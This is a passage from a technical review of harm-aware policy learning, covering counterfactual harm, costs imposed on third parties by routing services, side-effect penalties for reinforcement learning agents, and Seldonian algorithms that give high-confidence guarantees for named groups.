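According to the paper, treating everyone violates the limit. But 3.9 percent is an estimate of the maximum possible harm, with a standard error of 1.1 points, and the true figure may be well under 2.5 percent, or even zero. If the estimates are taken at face value, the conformal policy gives up two successes per 100 people to lower the maximum possible harm by about one and a half per 100.

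### Harm over repeated decisions

Many policies act on the same person repeatedly, as when a doctor adjusts a patient's drugs each month. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a policy chooses between surgery and medication twice for each of four patients. Surgery both times yields the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the decisions the patient would have done better with medication. Surgery followed by medication yields 29 and lowers that share to a quarter.

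Their method compares each action a with a reference action a′. In state x, meaning whatever the doctor currently knows about the patient, the harm rate is the share of such patients whose immediate outcome would be worse under a than under a′. The reference can be one fixed action or whatever a reference policy, such as the one now in use, would choose in that state. The learner subtracts a penalty from every recorded outcome:

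adjusted outcome = outcome − β × harm rate

It then runs fitted Q-iteration, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, on the adjusted outcomes. The algorithm repeatedly estimates the long-run value of each action from its immediate result and the estimated value of the next state. A larger β makes the learner more cautious.

Conformal policy learning prepares for the worst link between a person's two outcomes. Li and colleagues instead assume what the link is. They join the two outcome distributions with a *copula*, a function that specifies how two quantities vary together, and set its correlation ρ by hand. If the outcomes follow bell curves with means r(a) and r(a′), the harm rate is:

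Φ( (r(a′) − r(a)) / σ ), where σ² = σ_a² + σ_a′² − 2ρ·σ_a·σ_a′

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ_a and σ_a′ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes, and σ is the standard deviation of their difference. Suppose the mean outcome is 6 under the new action and 5 under the reference, and both standard deviations are 1. If the two outcomes are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the new action harms 24 percent of patients. With ρ = 0.5 it harms 16 percent, and as ρ approaches 1 the harm rate falls to zero. If patients who do well on one treatment tend to do badly on the other, the harm rate can reach 31 percent. All of these figures fit the same data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that data cannot reveal ρ and recommend trying a range of values.

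With enough data, the learned policy provably comes close to the best possible trade-off between outcome and penalty, and its total harm comes close to that of the policy that achieves this trade-off. The result about harm also requires the best action to be clearly better than the alternatives in most states. Unlike the conformal method, neither result guarantees that harm stays below a level chosen in advance. Both also assume that the harm estimates are nearly right, which they would not be if ρ were wrong.

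Their simulations set ρ to 1 and give the outcome the same random variation under both actions. Patients in the same state then all gain or all lose, so their average already shows the harm. In the linear simulation, a small penalty reduced the average size of the harm from 0.126 to 0.070 and the return from 2.30 to 2.26. The simulations are a good test of the penalty, but they contain none of the hidden harm that motivates the method.

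A second test uses 60 months of records for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with four drug combinations, one of which is the reference. A learner that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27 percent. With β = 5 and ρ = 0, the cautious learner had an outcome of 5.11 and a harm rate of 8 percent. Across the three values of ρ and the two larger penalties, its harm rate was 58 to 76 percent lower than that of the learner that ignored harm, and its outcome was 13 to 19 percent lower. Li and colleagues call the outcome comparable, which seems generous. Both learners did much better than the treatment pattern in the records, which had an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38 percent.

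These harm rates are estimates from the copula model. The policy that ignores harm has the same reported rate, 26.8 percent, at every value of ρ, although its rate should change with ρ according to the formula. The evaluation seems to have kept ρ fixed. If so, the results show how the assumed value of ρ affects the learned policy, but not how much it affects the measured harm. The test also compares every prescription with one fixed drug combination, so it doesn't show how many patients would do worse than under their doctors' existing practice.

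The definition also misses delayed harm in a sequence of decisions, because it compares only the immediate outcomes of each decision from the state the patient has already reached. If a drug given in January leads to resistance, the February comparison is between drugs for a patient who is already resistant. The resistance lowers the return by worsening the patient's later outcomes, but it doesn't count towards the harm rate.

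### The dispute over counterfactual harm

Both methods lower the average return to reduce a harm that nobody can observe. Researchers disagree about whether such a harm should influence decisions.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that a definition of harm must compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, because any definition based only on what happened conflicts with basic intuitions in some cases. Suppose 40 percent of patients with a disease recover untreated. Drug A cures half of all patients and has no effect on the rest, 40 percent of whom recover anyway, so 70 percent recover in total. Drug B cures 70 percent and kills the other 30 percent through a random toxic reaction. The recovery rates are identical, but out of every 100 patients, Drug B kills 12 who would have recovered untreated. Most doctors would surely prefer Drug A, but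 recovery rates alone cannot justify that preference.

Richens and colleagues also apply their definition to drug doses, using a dose-response model learned from randomized trials. They report that choosing doses by treatment effect leads to needless harm, and that their method finds doses that are significantly less harmful and work as well. But the relationship between a patient's outcomes at different doses has to come from the model, because the trials cannot reveal it.

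The statisticians Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud take the other side of the dispute and would judge a treatment by the outcomes that follow when doctors give it. In the 50 and 60 percent example, the new policy helps 10 more people per 100 than it harms, however many it harms. A decision-maker who gives harms and benefits equal weight will therefore always switch and doesn't need to know how many people it harms. One who gives a harm twice the weight of a benefit will switch only if the policy harms fewer than 10 people in 100, and the data are consistent with anything from 0 to 40. That person may keep the baseline and accept 10 fewer recoveries per 100 patients because of a guess about the number harmed, which no trial could check.

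This side also has an answer to the two-drug example. Doctors can record a toxic reaction as a separate outcome and score it worse than death from the disease. Ordinary data then distinguish Drug A from Drug B without counterfactuals. I find this the most practical argument in the dispute, but a defender of counterfactual harm can ask why death from the drug should score worse than death from the disease.

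The natural reason to think a drug harmed some of the patients who died is that they would have lived without it. This is a counterfactual claim, so outcome data alone cannot confirm it for any one patient. Covariates can narrow the range of plausible estimates, and knowledge of how the drug works can sometimes narrow it further.

Even those who accept counterfactual harm have to decide what to compare an outcome with. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) adds a utility for each outcome and a *default utility* to a causal model, and counts an action as harmful only if it causes an outcome worse than the default. The fraction negatively affected instead compares each person's outcome with what they would have had under the baseline. By that comparison, moving all 50 appointments in the earlier example to group A harms the 25 members of group B who had one. If the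 default is having no appointment, the same decision harms nobody. The right default depends on what those 25 people were entitled to expect, which outcome data cannot show.

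## People whose losses the reward does not count

A patient in a trial at least appears in the data, so an analyst can put limits on how many patients a new policy harms. A third party, whose outcome does not enter the reward, usually leaves no record at all. Write W for a policy's total effect on welfare, J for its return and E for its effect on everyone else, with E divided by the number of people served so that the units match:

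W = J + E

An average guarantee limits how far J can fall when a new policy replaces the baseline, but it doesn't limit E. Imagine two towns whose users behave identically, so that a service collects the same records in both. Under the new policy, outsiders in the first town are unaffected, while outsiders in the second lose K per user. A learning algorithm that has only these records will accept the policy equally often in both towns, however large K is. Changing the tolerance or the error probability doesn't help, because both refer to J.

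### A shortcut through a side street

Suppose 1,000 drivers take a highway every morning and each needs 20 minutes. A navigation service adopts a policy that sends 200 of them down a side street. Those 200 now need 15 minutes, and the other 800 need 19 because the highway is less crowded. Together the drivers save 200 × 5 + 800 × 1 = 1,800 minutes, or 1.8 per driver. The street has 300 residents, and each loses 8 minutes getting out of it, which comes to 2,400 minutes, or 2.4 per driver. J rises by 1.8, E falls by 2.4 and total welfare falls by 0.6.

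If only 100 people lived on the street and each lost the same 8 minutes, they would lose 800 minutes in total and welfare would rise by 1.0 per driver. The service's trip log would be the same in both cases.

Logging more trips makes the service more certain of the drivers' saving. If trip times are independent with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, the lower 95 percent confidence bound on the saving is about 1.36 minutes with 1,000 trips under each policy and about 1.76 minutes with 100,000. The extra trips add no information about the residents, so the change in total welfare could still be positive or negative.

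A limit on the policy's actions can protect residents where a limit on J can't. In this example, residents lose a total of 12 minutes for each diverted car. If they never lose more than that per car, a service that diverts at most 50 cars keeps their total loss to at most 600 minutes. But someone has to measure the 12 minutes on the street. Laroche and colleagues' rule of copying the baseline also limits actions, but only until the service has enough records of its own users.

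### The provider's utility and society's

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, describe this gap with two utilities. The provider's utility, U, is the value it gets from running a system with settings θ, and the social utility, B, is the benefit to people and their environment. The provider doesn't know B and has to work with its own version, B̂.

They begin with an unusually well-meaning provider. It considers the settings at which neither U nor B̂ can rise without the other falling, and picks the one with the highest B̂. Call this choice θ\*, and call θ° the choice it would make if it knew B. The externality is then:

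ΔB = B(θ\*) − B(θ°)

A negative value means harm. The provider may misjudge what its users need or leave out non-users altogether. A home-rental platform could accept guests from every group at equal rates while its listings drive up rents for neighbours who never use it. Kulynych and colleagues show that, for a certain class of utility functions, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in B̂. This result holds only for very small errors, so it does not apply when a provider leaves out every resident of a town.

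ΔB measures the shortfall from the best available settings, not from the baseline. If the plan with the highest B saves thousands of drivers time but leaves one street worse off than before, ΔB for that plan is still zero.

A fairness constraint that covers only users does not protect the other people a system affects. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) give the example of Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*. Waze could offer its drivers routes that satisfy some definition of fairness and still crowd the streets along those routes. It had no explicit way to get feedback from people who are affected by its routing but don't use the app. Even a provider that wants to prevent this crowding may see it only after deployment, especially when several apps send drivers into the same streets.

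Overdorf and colleagues also doubt that providers will want to fix such problems, since providers can profit from letting others bear the harm. They want providers to take responsibility for this harm through stricter design practices, regulation, taxation and democratic oversight. Where that fails, they propose *protective optimization technologies*, tools that let affected people change a system's inputs from outside so that its optimization does less harm. Some residents already do this by reporting road closures and heavy traffic on their streets to Waze, so that it sends drivers elsewhere.

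### Keeping through traffic out of Leonia

Kulynych and colleagues develop such a tool for towns next to busy highways, like Leonia, New Jersey, near a bridge into New York City. As Waze grew more popular, it sent more drivers through Leonia whenever the highway was slow. The town briefly closed its streets to non-local traffic, but the closure turned out to be illegal.

The proposed alternative is to make the shortcut slower. The model assumes that Waze sends drivers through town whenever that takes less time than the highway, t\*. The town can slow down individual road segments, for example with speed bumps, traffic lights or lower limits. It wants to change as little road as possible, so it solves this problem:

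minimize the total length of the roads it changes, subject to: every route through town takes at least t\*

Using map data for Leonia, with 251 junctions and 661 road segments, Kulynych and colleagues calculated that Waze would start sending drivers through town when highway speed fell to about 31 miles per hour. If the town could make each segment take up to 25 percent longer to drive, that threshold would drop to 26 miles per hour. With increases of up to 75 percent, it would drop to 19. In Lieusaint, a larger town in France, increases of up to 75 percent lowered the threshold from 16 miles per hour to about 10.

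This protection also makes residents' own trips across town longer, more so in Lieusaint than in Leonia. The method fails if the highway comes to a standstill, since any route through town is then faster. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that the traffic would probably move to other places, so the people there would become third parties to Leonia's plan. All of these figures come from a map and an assumed routing rule, so they show what a town could attempt but don't measure how much traffic it would avoid.

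A second case is people whom a bank wrongly refuses a loan. Volunteers take out and repay carefully chosen loans so that the bank's model, when next retrained on the bank's records, will approve more applicants like those refused. In a simulation with 800 past loans, ten such loans reduced wrongful refusals in the target group by nine, or by seven when ordinary customers also took out loans in the meantime. The bank also approved more people who would not repay, so part of the harm shifted to the bank, and possibly to borrowers who could not afford their loans.

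### Adding the external term to the objective

A provider willing to count outsiders could write their losses into its objective. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, set out six steps for doing so. The provider starts with its original objective, identifies everyone affected and what they want, and works out why it missed them. It then chooses a way to quantify the effect, looks for feedback between different effects, and decides at which level of the organisation to deal with them. In its simplest form, the new objective is:

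minimize: internal cost + γ × external harm − δ × external benefit

Here γ and δ are weights, unrelated to the discount factor and the error probability that share these letters. In the side-street example, the new policy saves drivers 1,800 minutes, but residents lose 2,400. With γ = 1, the service would reject the policy. The break-even weight is 1,800 / 2,400 = 0.75, so a service that counts a resident's minute as half a driver's minute would send the cars.

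Nokhiz and colleagues borrow several methods from economics for setting such terms. A cost-benefit analysis compares the two sides directly, as above. A tax charges for the harm, here equivalent to 12 minutes for each diverted car. A social welfare function adds up everyone's gains and losses, and a cap limits the harmful activity. With a cap on cars in the side street, the service would not have to decide how much a resident's minute is worth, but somebody would still have to decide how many cars to allow.

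One of their worked examples shows how easily an objective can leave out the losses of people close at hand. A company assigns employees time slots at the water cooler to shorten queues. Its objective counts waiting time but not the conversations employees lose, so the schedule can harm the people it is meant to help. The fix adds a penalty for each pair of colleagues in different slots and subtracts a benefit for each pair who share one. The company would need to estimate what each pair's conversations are worth, and the example gives no method for doing so.

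*Rethinking Optimization* is a position paper and tests none of its formulas on data. Nokhiz and colleagues admit that finding all the affected people and their goals remains difficult, that the weights depend on context, and that their framework does not settle conflicts between values. The framework lets a provider include E but does not supply it.

### Rewarding an agent for what it leaves to others

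Research on AI safety has tried to fill in E when nobody knows exactly who the outsiders are. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give a learning agent credit for the state in which it leaves the world. The agent acts first, and others act once it has finished. On every step but the last, it receives its own reward r₁, multiplied by a weight α₁. On the last step, which leads to the final state s′, it receives:

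α₁·r₁ + γ·α₂·Σ P(V)·V(s′)

Each V is a value function, a guess at how much future reward someone could collect starting from s′, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. γ is again the discount factor. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much others count, and the agent ignores them when α₂ = 0.

The sum rewards the agent for helping others as well as for not hurting them. Another version uses the lowest V(s′) among all the guesses, to guard against rare disasters. A third replaces V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward for leaving someone worse off than at the start but gains nothing for leaving them better off. This is the closest of the three to a no-worse-than-baseline rule for outsiders. But it only penalizes harm, so an agent will still leave others worse off if it gains enough for itself.

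The versions lead to different behaviour in a small simulated world where agents take turns playing with a doll. Under the sum, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst case, it leaves the doll as near as possible to the farthest agent. Under the third version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would hurt one of the others.

For agents that act at the same time, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add a share of the others' expected reward at every step. In their test, two agents each need a hammer, some wood and the only key to a factory, and each loses a point for every step. The second agent follows a fixed routine and cannot finish if the first one leaves with the key. With α₁ = 1, the first agent learned one of three behaviours:

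| Caring coefficient α₂ | First agent | Its reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Very little concern for others is enough here because the first agent gives up so little. The same calculation gave a threshold of 0.75 in the side street.

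Concern for one outsider can also hurt another. In another example, the shortest path to an exit crosses somebody's garden. With a coefficient of 1 for the gardener, the agent takes a longer path. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence around the garden, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too.

All of this depends on the list of value functions and their probabilities. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that developers might get them by observing the environment, running simulations or crowdsourcing, but they leave the problem unsolved. They also warn that if the guesses are wrong, developers may believe a policy protects people when it doesn't. A routing service would have to guess how much residents value a quiet street, and it could not correct that guess from its trip log.

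### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, make do without guesses about other people's preferences. Their agent gets extra reward for staying able to do other tasks later. If it breaks a vase while crossing a room, it can no longer do any task that involves the vase. The extra reward in state s is:

r_aux(s) = β·D(s)·Σ F(i)·V_i(s), where V_i(s) is the average of γ^N_i(s)

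F(i) is the probability of future task i, and N_i(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from s. With γ = 0.9, a task three steps away contributes 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and an impossible task contributes nothing. D equals 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that. The developers set the weight β as high as they can without preventing the agent from finishing its current task.

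The reward has an unwelcome effect when other people use things up. A diner who eats a plate of sushi makes every future task with that sushi impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the plate away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's state with the state s′ that a default policy, such as doing nothing, would have produced. If events involve no chance, V_i(s) becomes:

min( V_i(s), V_i(s′) )

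The agent then earns nothing for saving the sushi, because the diner would have eaten it anyway. In environments without random events, the default policy provably always earns the most extra reward, so an agent with no task of its own has no reason to interfere. The proof does not cover environments with random events.

They tested the method in small grid worlds. The table gives the average number of harmful acts per run and includes a simpler method that only rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state:

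| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no default policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method works wherever it can run, but it ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. The neural network version can handle that puzzle but still causes about one harmful act per run, which is better than three but not good in a world with three boxes.

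The agent never has to ask anyone what they want, but the method relies on strong assumptions instead. It treats every possible goal state as equally likely to matter, and it uses the agent's own abilities to determine whether a task is possible. If a robot can climb over an obstacle, the method would count little harm in leaving it in the way of someone who can't. Krakovna and colleagues also take the default policy as given and leave how to choose it to later work.

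This reward also handles temporary losses poorly. A traffic jam that clears by ten o'clock rules out hardly any future tasks, so the residents' 2,400 lost minutes would barely affect the reward, even if they lost that much time every morning.

### Power plants and the people downwind

Environmental health researchers sometimes have records of the outsiders. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* asks which of 459 US coal-fired power plants should get scrubbers, equipment that removes at least 90 percent of a plant's sulfur dioxide. The policy acts on the plants, but the outcome is the death rate among people in 35,036 ZIP code areas, some far away. The 2005 death rates come from 2,213,471 records of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

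The term *bipartite* means that the units the policy treats and the units whose outcomes matter are two separate sets. There is *interference* because one plant's scrubber affects many areas and each area receives pollution from many plants. A model based on weather data estimates how strongly each plant's emissions reach each area. Call that strength H_ij for area i and plant j, and let A_j be 1 if the plant has a scrubber and 0 if not. The exposure of area i to scrubbers is:

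(1/J) × Σ H_ij·A_j

J here is the number of plants. If three plants have strengths of 6, 3 and 0, and the first and third have scrubbers, the exposure is (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2. The study assumes that an area's death rate changes linearly with exposure, with a slope that depends on characteristics such as smoking and income. It also assumes that plants affect death rates only through total exposure, and that the recorded characteristics account for any other differences between more and less exposed areas.

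Under this model, 99 percent of scrubbers would reduce deaths, but poorer areas would benefit less. The study defines poorer areas as the quarter with the highest share of Medicare enrollees who also qualify for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. A policy that maximizes the total benefit widens the gap between richer and poorer areas. Minimizing that gap reduces the total benefit, largely because richer areas gain less.

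Scrubbers for all 459 plants would cost an estimated $48.8 billion. Starting from the scrubbers that existed in 2005, the method found no fairer plan with 20 percent of that sum, but it did with 30 percent. The study also tried guaranteeing richer areas at least the benefit they would get from the total-maximizing policy with a 20 percent budget. Meeting that guarantee also took 30 percent and left a wider gap than the fair policy without it.

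In a simulation from the same study, areas fall into two groups of equal size. The average effect of a scrubber is −261.6 in one group and +105.6 in the other, or −156.0 for both together, where a lower number means fewer deaths. A learner that optimizes only the total installs more scrubbers as its budget grows, which leaves the second group worse off. The planner could not avoid this conflict by treating the groups differently, because every scrubber affects both. These effects are invented, and nothing like them appears in the real data.

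The study links each plant to recorded deaths in particular places, which is better than guesswork, but it does not certify anything. It reports no statistical uncertainty for the policies it learns, and its linear model is a strong assumption. Its records also leave out illnesses that don't lead to death and people who are not on Medicare, including nearly all children.

### What a certificate for third parties needs

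Suppose a city wanted the same kind of promise for residents that the service can make about its drivers:

P( E(new) ≥ E(baseline) − ζ_E ) ≥ 1 − δ

E is a sum over people, so someone has to list everyone affected. For a routing service, the list would have to include people in the next town, which gets the traffic if the first town slows its streets. For an automated car, it includes road users outside the vehicle, and for an AI agent with internet access, it may include anyone whose computer the agent can reach. A total, like an average, can hide harm to a subgroup, so if the list covers several streets, each needs its own bound.

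The city also needs a recorded outcome, such as travel time, noise or injuries, for everyone on the list or at least a representative sample. Complaints are a poor substitute because people who don't know that an app is causing the traffic have no reason to complain to its owner.

The hardest part is predicting E(new) before anyone has used the new policy. For users, importance sampling reweights old records one person at a time. But a resident's morning depends on where the service sends all 1,000 drivers, so for residents it must reweight whole mornings. Suppose the old policy sent each driver down the side street with probability 0.1 and the new one would do so with probability 0.2. A typical morning in the log, with 100 cars in the street, gets a weight of about 10⁻¹⁶, while a morning with 200 cars would get a weight of about 2 × 10¹⁹. The reweighted average is unbiased in theory, but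 it is useless in practice because the log will almost never contain a morning with 200 cars.

The city therefore needs a causal model of interference, as in the power plant study, to predict the effect of 200 cars from mornings with about 100. A straight line may be reasonable for pollution, but traffic often gets much worse near a road's capacity, in which case a line fitted to quiet mornings would understate the residents' loss. Experiments that vary the policy across whole districts can supply better data. Even so, a month of records with 30,000 trips covers only 30 mornings on any one street, so the bound on E will usually be much looser than the bound on J.

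Finally, the residents need their own baseline. The drivers' baseline is the old routing policy. The residents' baseline could be their street under that policy or their street before navigation apps existed. If a competing app already sends 150 cars a morning down the street, those cars count as a loss only against the second baseline.

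## Guarantees for named groups, tested on recorded data

A trip log contains data on users but not on residents of a side street. If the provider records which group each user belongs to, it can use a *Seldonian algorithm* to test each group's return separately before replacing the baseline. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) named these algorithms after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

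### The steps of a Seldonian algorithm

The operator, meaning whoever applies the algorithm, starts by writing down one or more behavioural constraints, each with its own error probability:

P( c_i(new) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ_i

The function c_i measures one kind of undesirable behaviour, and any value above zero is unacceptable. If the bank is worried about pensioners, it can set c_i to their average return under the old rule minus their average return under the new one, which is positive exactly when the new rule makes them worse off on average. As in the average guarantee, the probability is over the random data the algorithm learns from.

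The remaining steps resemble high-confidence policy improvement, except that the algorithm tests every constraint instead of the return. In *candidate selection*, it searches the training records for a single promising policy. In the *safety test*, it uses the held-out records to compute an upper confidence bound on each c_i. It releases the candidate only if every bound is at or below zero, and otherwise outputs "no solution found".

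If a candidate fails the test, the algorithm does not try another. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) applies the same scheme to the way a model encodes its data, and it also stops after one failed test. A refusal can have several causes. The University of Massachusetts research group's plain-language *AI Safety* page mentions constraints that contradict each other, as several common definitions of fairness do, and demands for high confidence from very little data.

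Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if its bounds are only approximate, as with a t-test. They count high-confidence policy improvement and SPIBB as part of the same family, but with only one constraint, that the main objective must not fall. The newer framework lets the operator choose what else must not get worse. It does not protect against behaviour the operator never considered, so it does not test for harm to a group that nobody lists.

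### A floor for each group or a limit on the gap

To protect every named group against loss, the operator gives each group k its own floor:

P( J_k(new) ≥ J_k(baseline) − ζ_k ) ≥ 1 − δ_k

Most published tests of Seldonian algorithms use a different kind of constraint, which requires an algorithm to treat groups about equally. For returns, it would read:

| J_A(new) − J_B(new) | ≤ ε

The two constraints can disagree in both directions. Suppose the baseline earns 0.70 for group A and 0.50 for group B, and the operator allows a gap of at most 0.10:

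| New policy | Group A | Group B | Gap small enough? | Both at or above baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lose | 0.52 | 0.48 | yes | no |
| Mostly A gains | 0.80 | 0.51 | no | yes |
| Mostly B gains | 0.72 | 0.65 | yes | yes |

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studies a constraint on the gap between groups, using messages that remind patients to pick up prescriptions. In the records, women picked up their prescriptions more often than men, and a policy trained only to raise the overall pickup rate widened the gap. This is a problem of unequal benefit, which can occur even if men also pick up more prescriptions than before. Guo and colleagues reduce the gap by giving more weight in training to the group that is behind. They point out that the other group's weight can turn negative, and the policy is then trained to make that group's results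 worse. A floor for each group would prevent this only where the group's results would otherwise fall below the baseline.

### What a floor costs a small group

A separate test for a minority has only the minority's records to work with. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the operator knows the baseline's return exactly, and n people try the new policy. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent rewards within a known range, then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

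J(new) ≥ observed average − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The square root is the margin by which the observed average must beat the baseline. At 95 percent confidence, with 10,000 users in total, it comes to:

| Who the test covers | People | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 0.012 |
| A group of 5 percent | 500 | 0.055 |
| A group of 1 percent | 100 | 0.122 |

To reduce the margin for the 5 percent minority to 0.012, the operator would need 10,000 members of that group, and therefore about 200,000 users in total.

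A wide margin blocks good policies as well as bad ones. If the baseline succeeds with 60 percent of people in every group and the new policy with 63 percent, the test on all 10,000 users will almost certainly pass. The test on the 500 minority users requires an observed success rate of about 65.5 percent, so the new policy will pass it only about one time in eight, even though it is better for them. A t-test would lower the margin to about 3.6 percentage points and raise the chance of passing to about 40 percent.

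These figures are for people who tried the new policy. With logs of the old policy, importance weights widen the range of the rewards. If the largest weight is 3, the reweighted rewards lie between 0 and 3, and the margin for 500 people triples to 0.164. Uncertainty about the baseline also widens the margin. If the operator has to estimate the baseline from another 500 members of the group, the two margins total 0.121 even without reweighting.

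With several groups, the usual precaution is to divide the error probability δ equally among the tests. For 20 groups of 500 people, each test uses δ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which raises the margin from 0.055 to 0.077. This 1.4-fold increase is fairly small because the margin depends on δ only through its logarithm. By comparison, having 500 records instead of 10,000 makes the margin 4.5 times as wide.

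The split isn't always necessary. If the algorithm tests one candidate and releases it only when every group passes, a policy that harms pensioners is released only if the pensioners' test wrongly passes it. That happens with probability at most δ, however many other groups there are. The split matters if the bank switches only the groups that pass, because each group then adds a separate chance of a wrong switch. But requiring every group to pass makes good policies harder to release. A good policy with a 90 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only about a 12 percent chance of passing them all.

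### Overlapping groups and changing populations

Separate tests for men, women, younger people and older people can all succeed while half the users lose. Suppose a policy changes returns as follows in four equally large groups:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Men | +3 | −1 |
| Women | −1 | +3 |

Men, women, younger people and older people each gain 1 on average, but younger women and older men lose. The operator can also list the combinations as groups, but their number grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 users average about ten per combination. On a scale from 0 to 1, the margin for ten people is 0.39, or 0.70 once δ is split across the combinations.

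Group floors have an advantage over an average guarantee when the mix of users changes. In the earlier example, where 95 percent of users go from 100 to 102 and the rest fall to 80, the average stays above the baseline only while the users who lose make up less than about 9 percent of the total. At 10 percent, the average is 99.8. If every group is at or above its own baseline, the average is too, whatever the mix. But each group's test assumes that its members keep responding as they did in the records.

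### Grade prediction and insulin doses

Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian regression algorithm on records of 43,303 students in Brazil, using nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's grade point average (GPA) over the first three semesters of university. They compared it with linear regression, a neural network and a random forest. All three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the difference in average error was about 0.3 points on a 4-point scale, according to the University of Massachusetts page. The operator required a difference of at most 0.05. Both variants of the Seldonian algorithm stayed within this limit, with a guarantee of approximately 95 percent, and always returned a solution.

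This is a gap constraint on prediction errors. If the predictions were half a point too high for both men and women, they would satisfy it. The test is also easier than a test of a policy would be. Each student's actual GPA is on record whatever the algorithm predicts, so any predictor can be tested on every held-out student. For a policy, the records show only the outcome of the action that the old rule took. The test is also easier because the sample has only two groups to compare and tens of thousands of students.

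The data also don't match the use that the research group describes, which is filtering applications. Only students who enrolled have university grades, so the records leave out applicants whom the university turned away. The guarantee doesn't cover those applicants unless they resemble the students who got in.

A further test on the same data involved predicting whether a student's GPA would exceed 3.0, under each of five common definitions of fairness. Over 250 trials, the Seldonian classifiers kept violations within the permitted 5 percent for all five definitions. Two other fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one. Neither had the option of returning no classifier, which may explain part of the difference when data were scarce.

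The insulin experiment in the same paper comes closer to a no-worse-than-baseline rule. A policy sets the dose that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal, and the constraint is that low blood sugar must not become more prevalent than under the initial policy. In a simulator of human metabolism, Thomas and colleagues compared their Seldonian algorithm with a similar one that had no constraint but whose reward penalized low blood sugar. The unconstrained algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. The experiment shows that a separate constraint can prevent harm that a penalty in the reward does not. But the constraint protects only one outcome of a simulated patient, and Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof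 of principle.

### RobinHood and its critics

Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019) present RobinHood in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*. The algorithm applies the Seldonian approach to one-off decisions recorded in a log. Operators write their own definitions of fairness, and the researchers prove that the probability of an unfair solution stays below a limit the operator sets. They tested RobinHood on German credit data for loan approvals, on criminal recidivism data released by the news organisation ProPublica, and on a tutoring system, for which they ran a user study and tried several definitions of fairness. In each case they report fair policies that performed competitively with other bandit algorithms.

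The tests cover more realistic decisions than grade prediction does, but "fair" has a narrow meaning in them. In the NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2019), one reviewer objected that it relies too heavily on the word, because RobinHood checks whether a model has certain statistical properties, and fairness measures are only examples of these. Likewise, RobinHood checks whether a policy leaves any group worse off than before only if the operator wrote that constraint.

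RobinHood searches for a candidate with a black-box optimizer, which tries out policies and uses only their scores. Guo and colleagues say this makes RobinHood hard to use on large datasets with many variables. They add that its high-probability guarantee can make it overly conservative and lead to a severe trade-off between fairness and reward. Their own method follows the gradient of the reward and of the gap, which scales better.

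The objection about scale seems right, but it applies to the search, not the safety test. The proof for Guo and colleagues' method shows that training converges, but it doesn't show that the resulting policy meets the constraint with a stated probability. An operator could use their search to select a candidate policy and still hold back records for a Seldonian test. Some of the caution would remain, because it comes from the small number of records for each group, as the margins above show.

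### A floor for every objective

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extend SPIBB to problems with several rewards, such as a patient's survival and the use of unusual treatments. Their guarantee sets a floor for each of them:

P( for every k: J_k(new) − J_k(baseline) > −ζ ) > 1 − δ

Here k indexes the objectives, and the probability expresses uncertainty about the true environment given the data. The algorithm searches the policies that satisfy the condition for the one with the highest weighted sum of returns, using weights the operator chooses.

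Satija and colleagues show that a guarantee on the weighted sum alone can accept a policy that does much worse on one objective. With equal weights, for example, a policy that gains 10 on one objective and loses 6 on another raises the sum by 4, so it passes. Separate floors also protect against badly chosen weights, because a policy that falls below any floor is rejected whatever the weights are.

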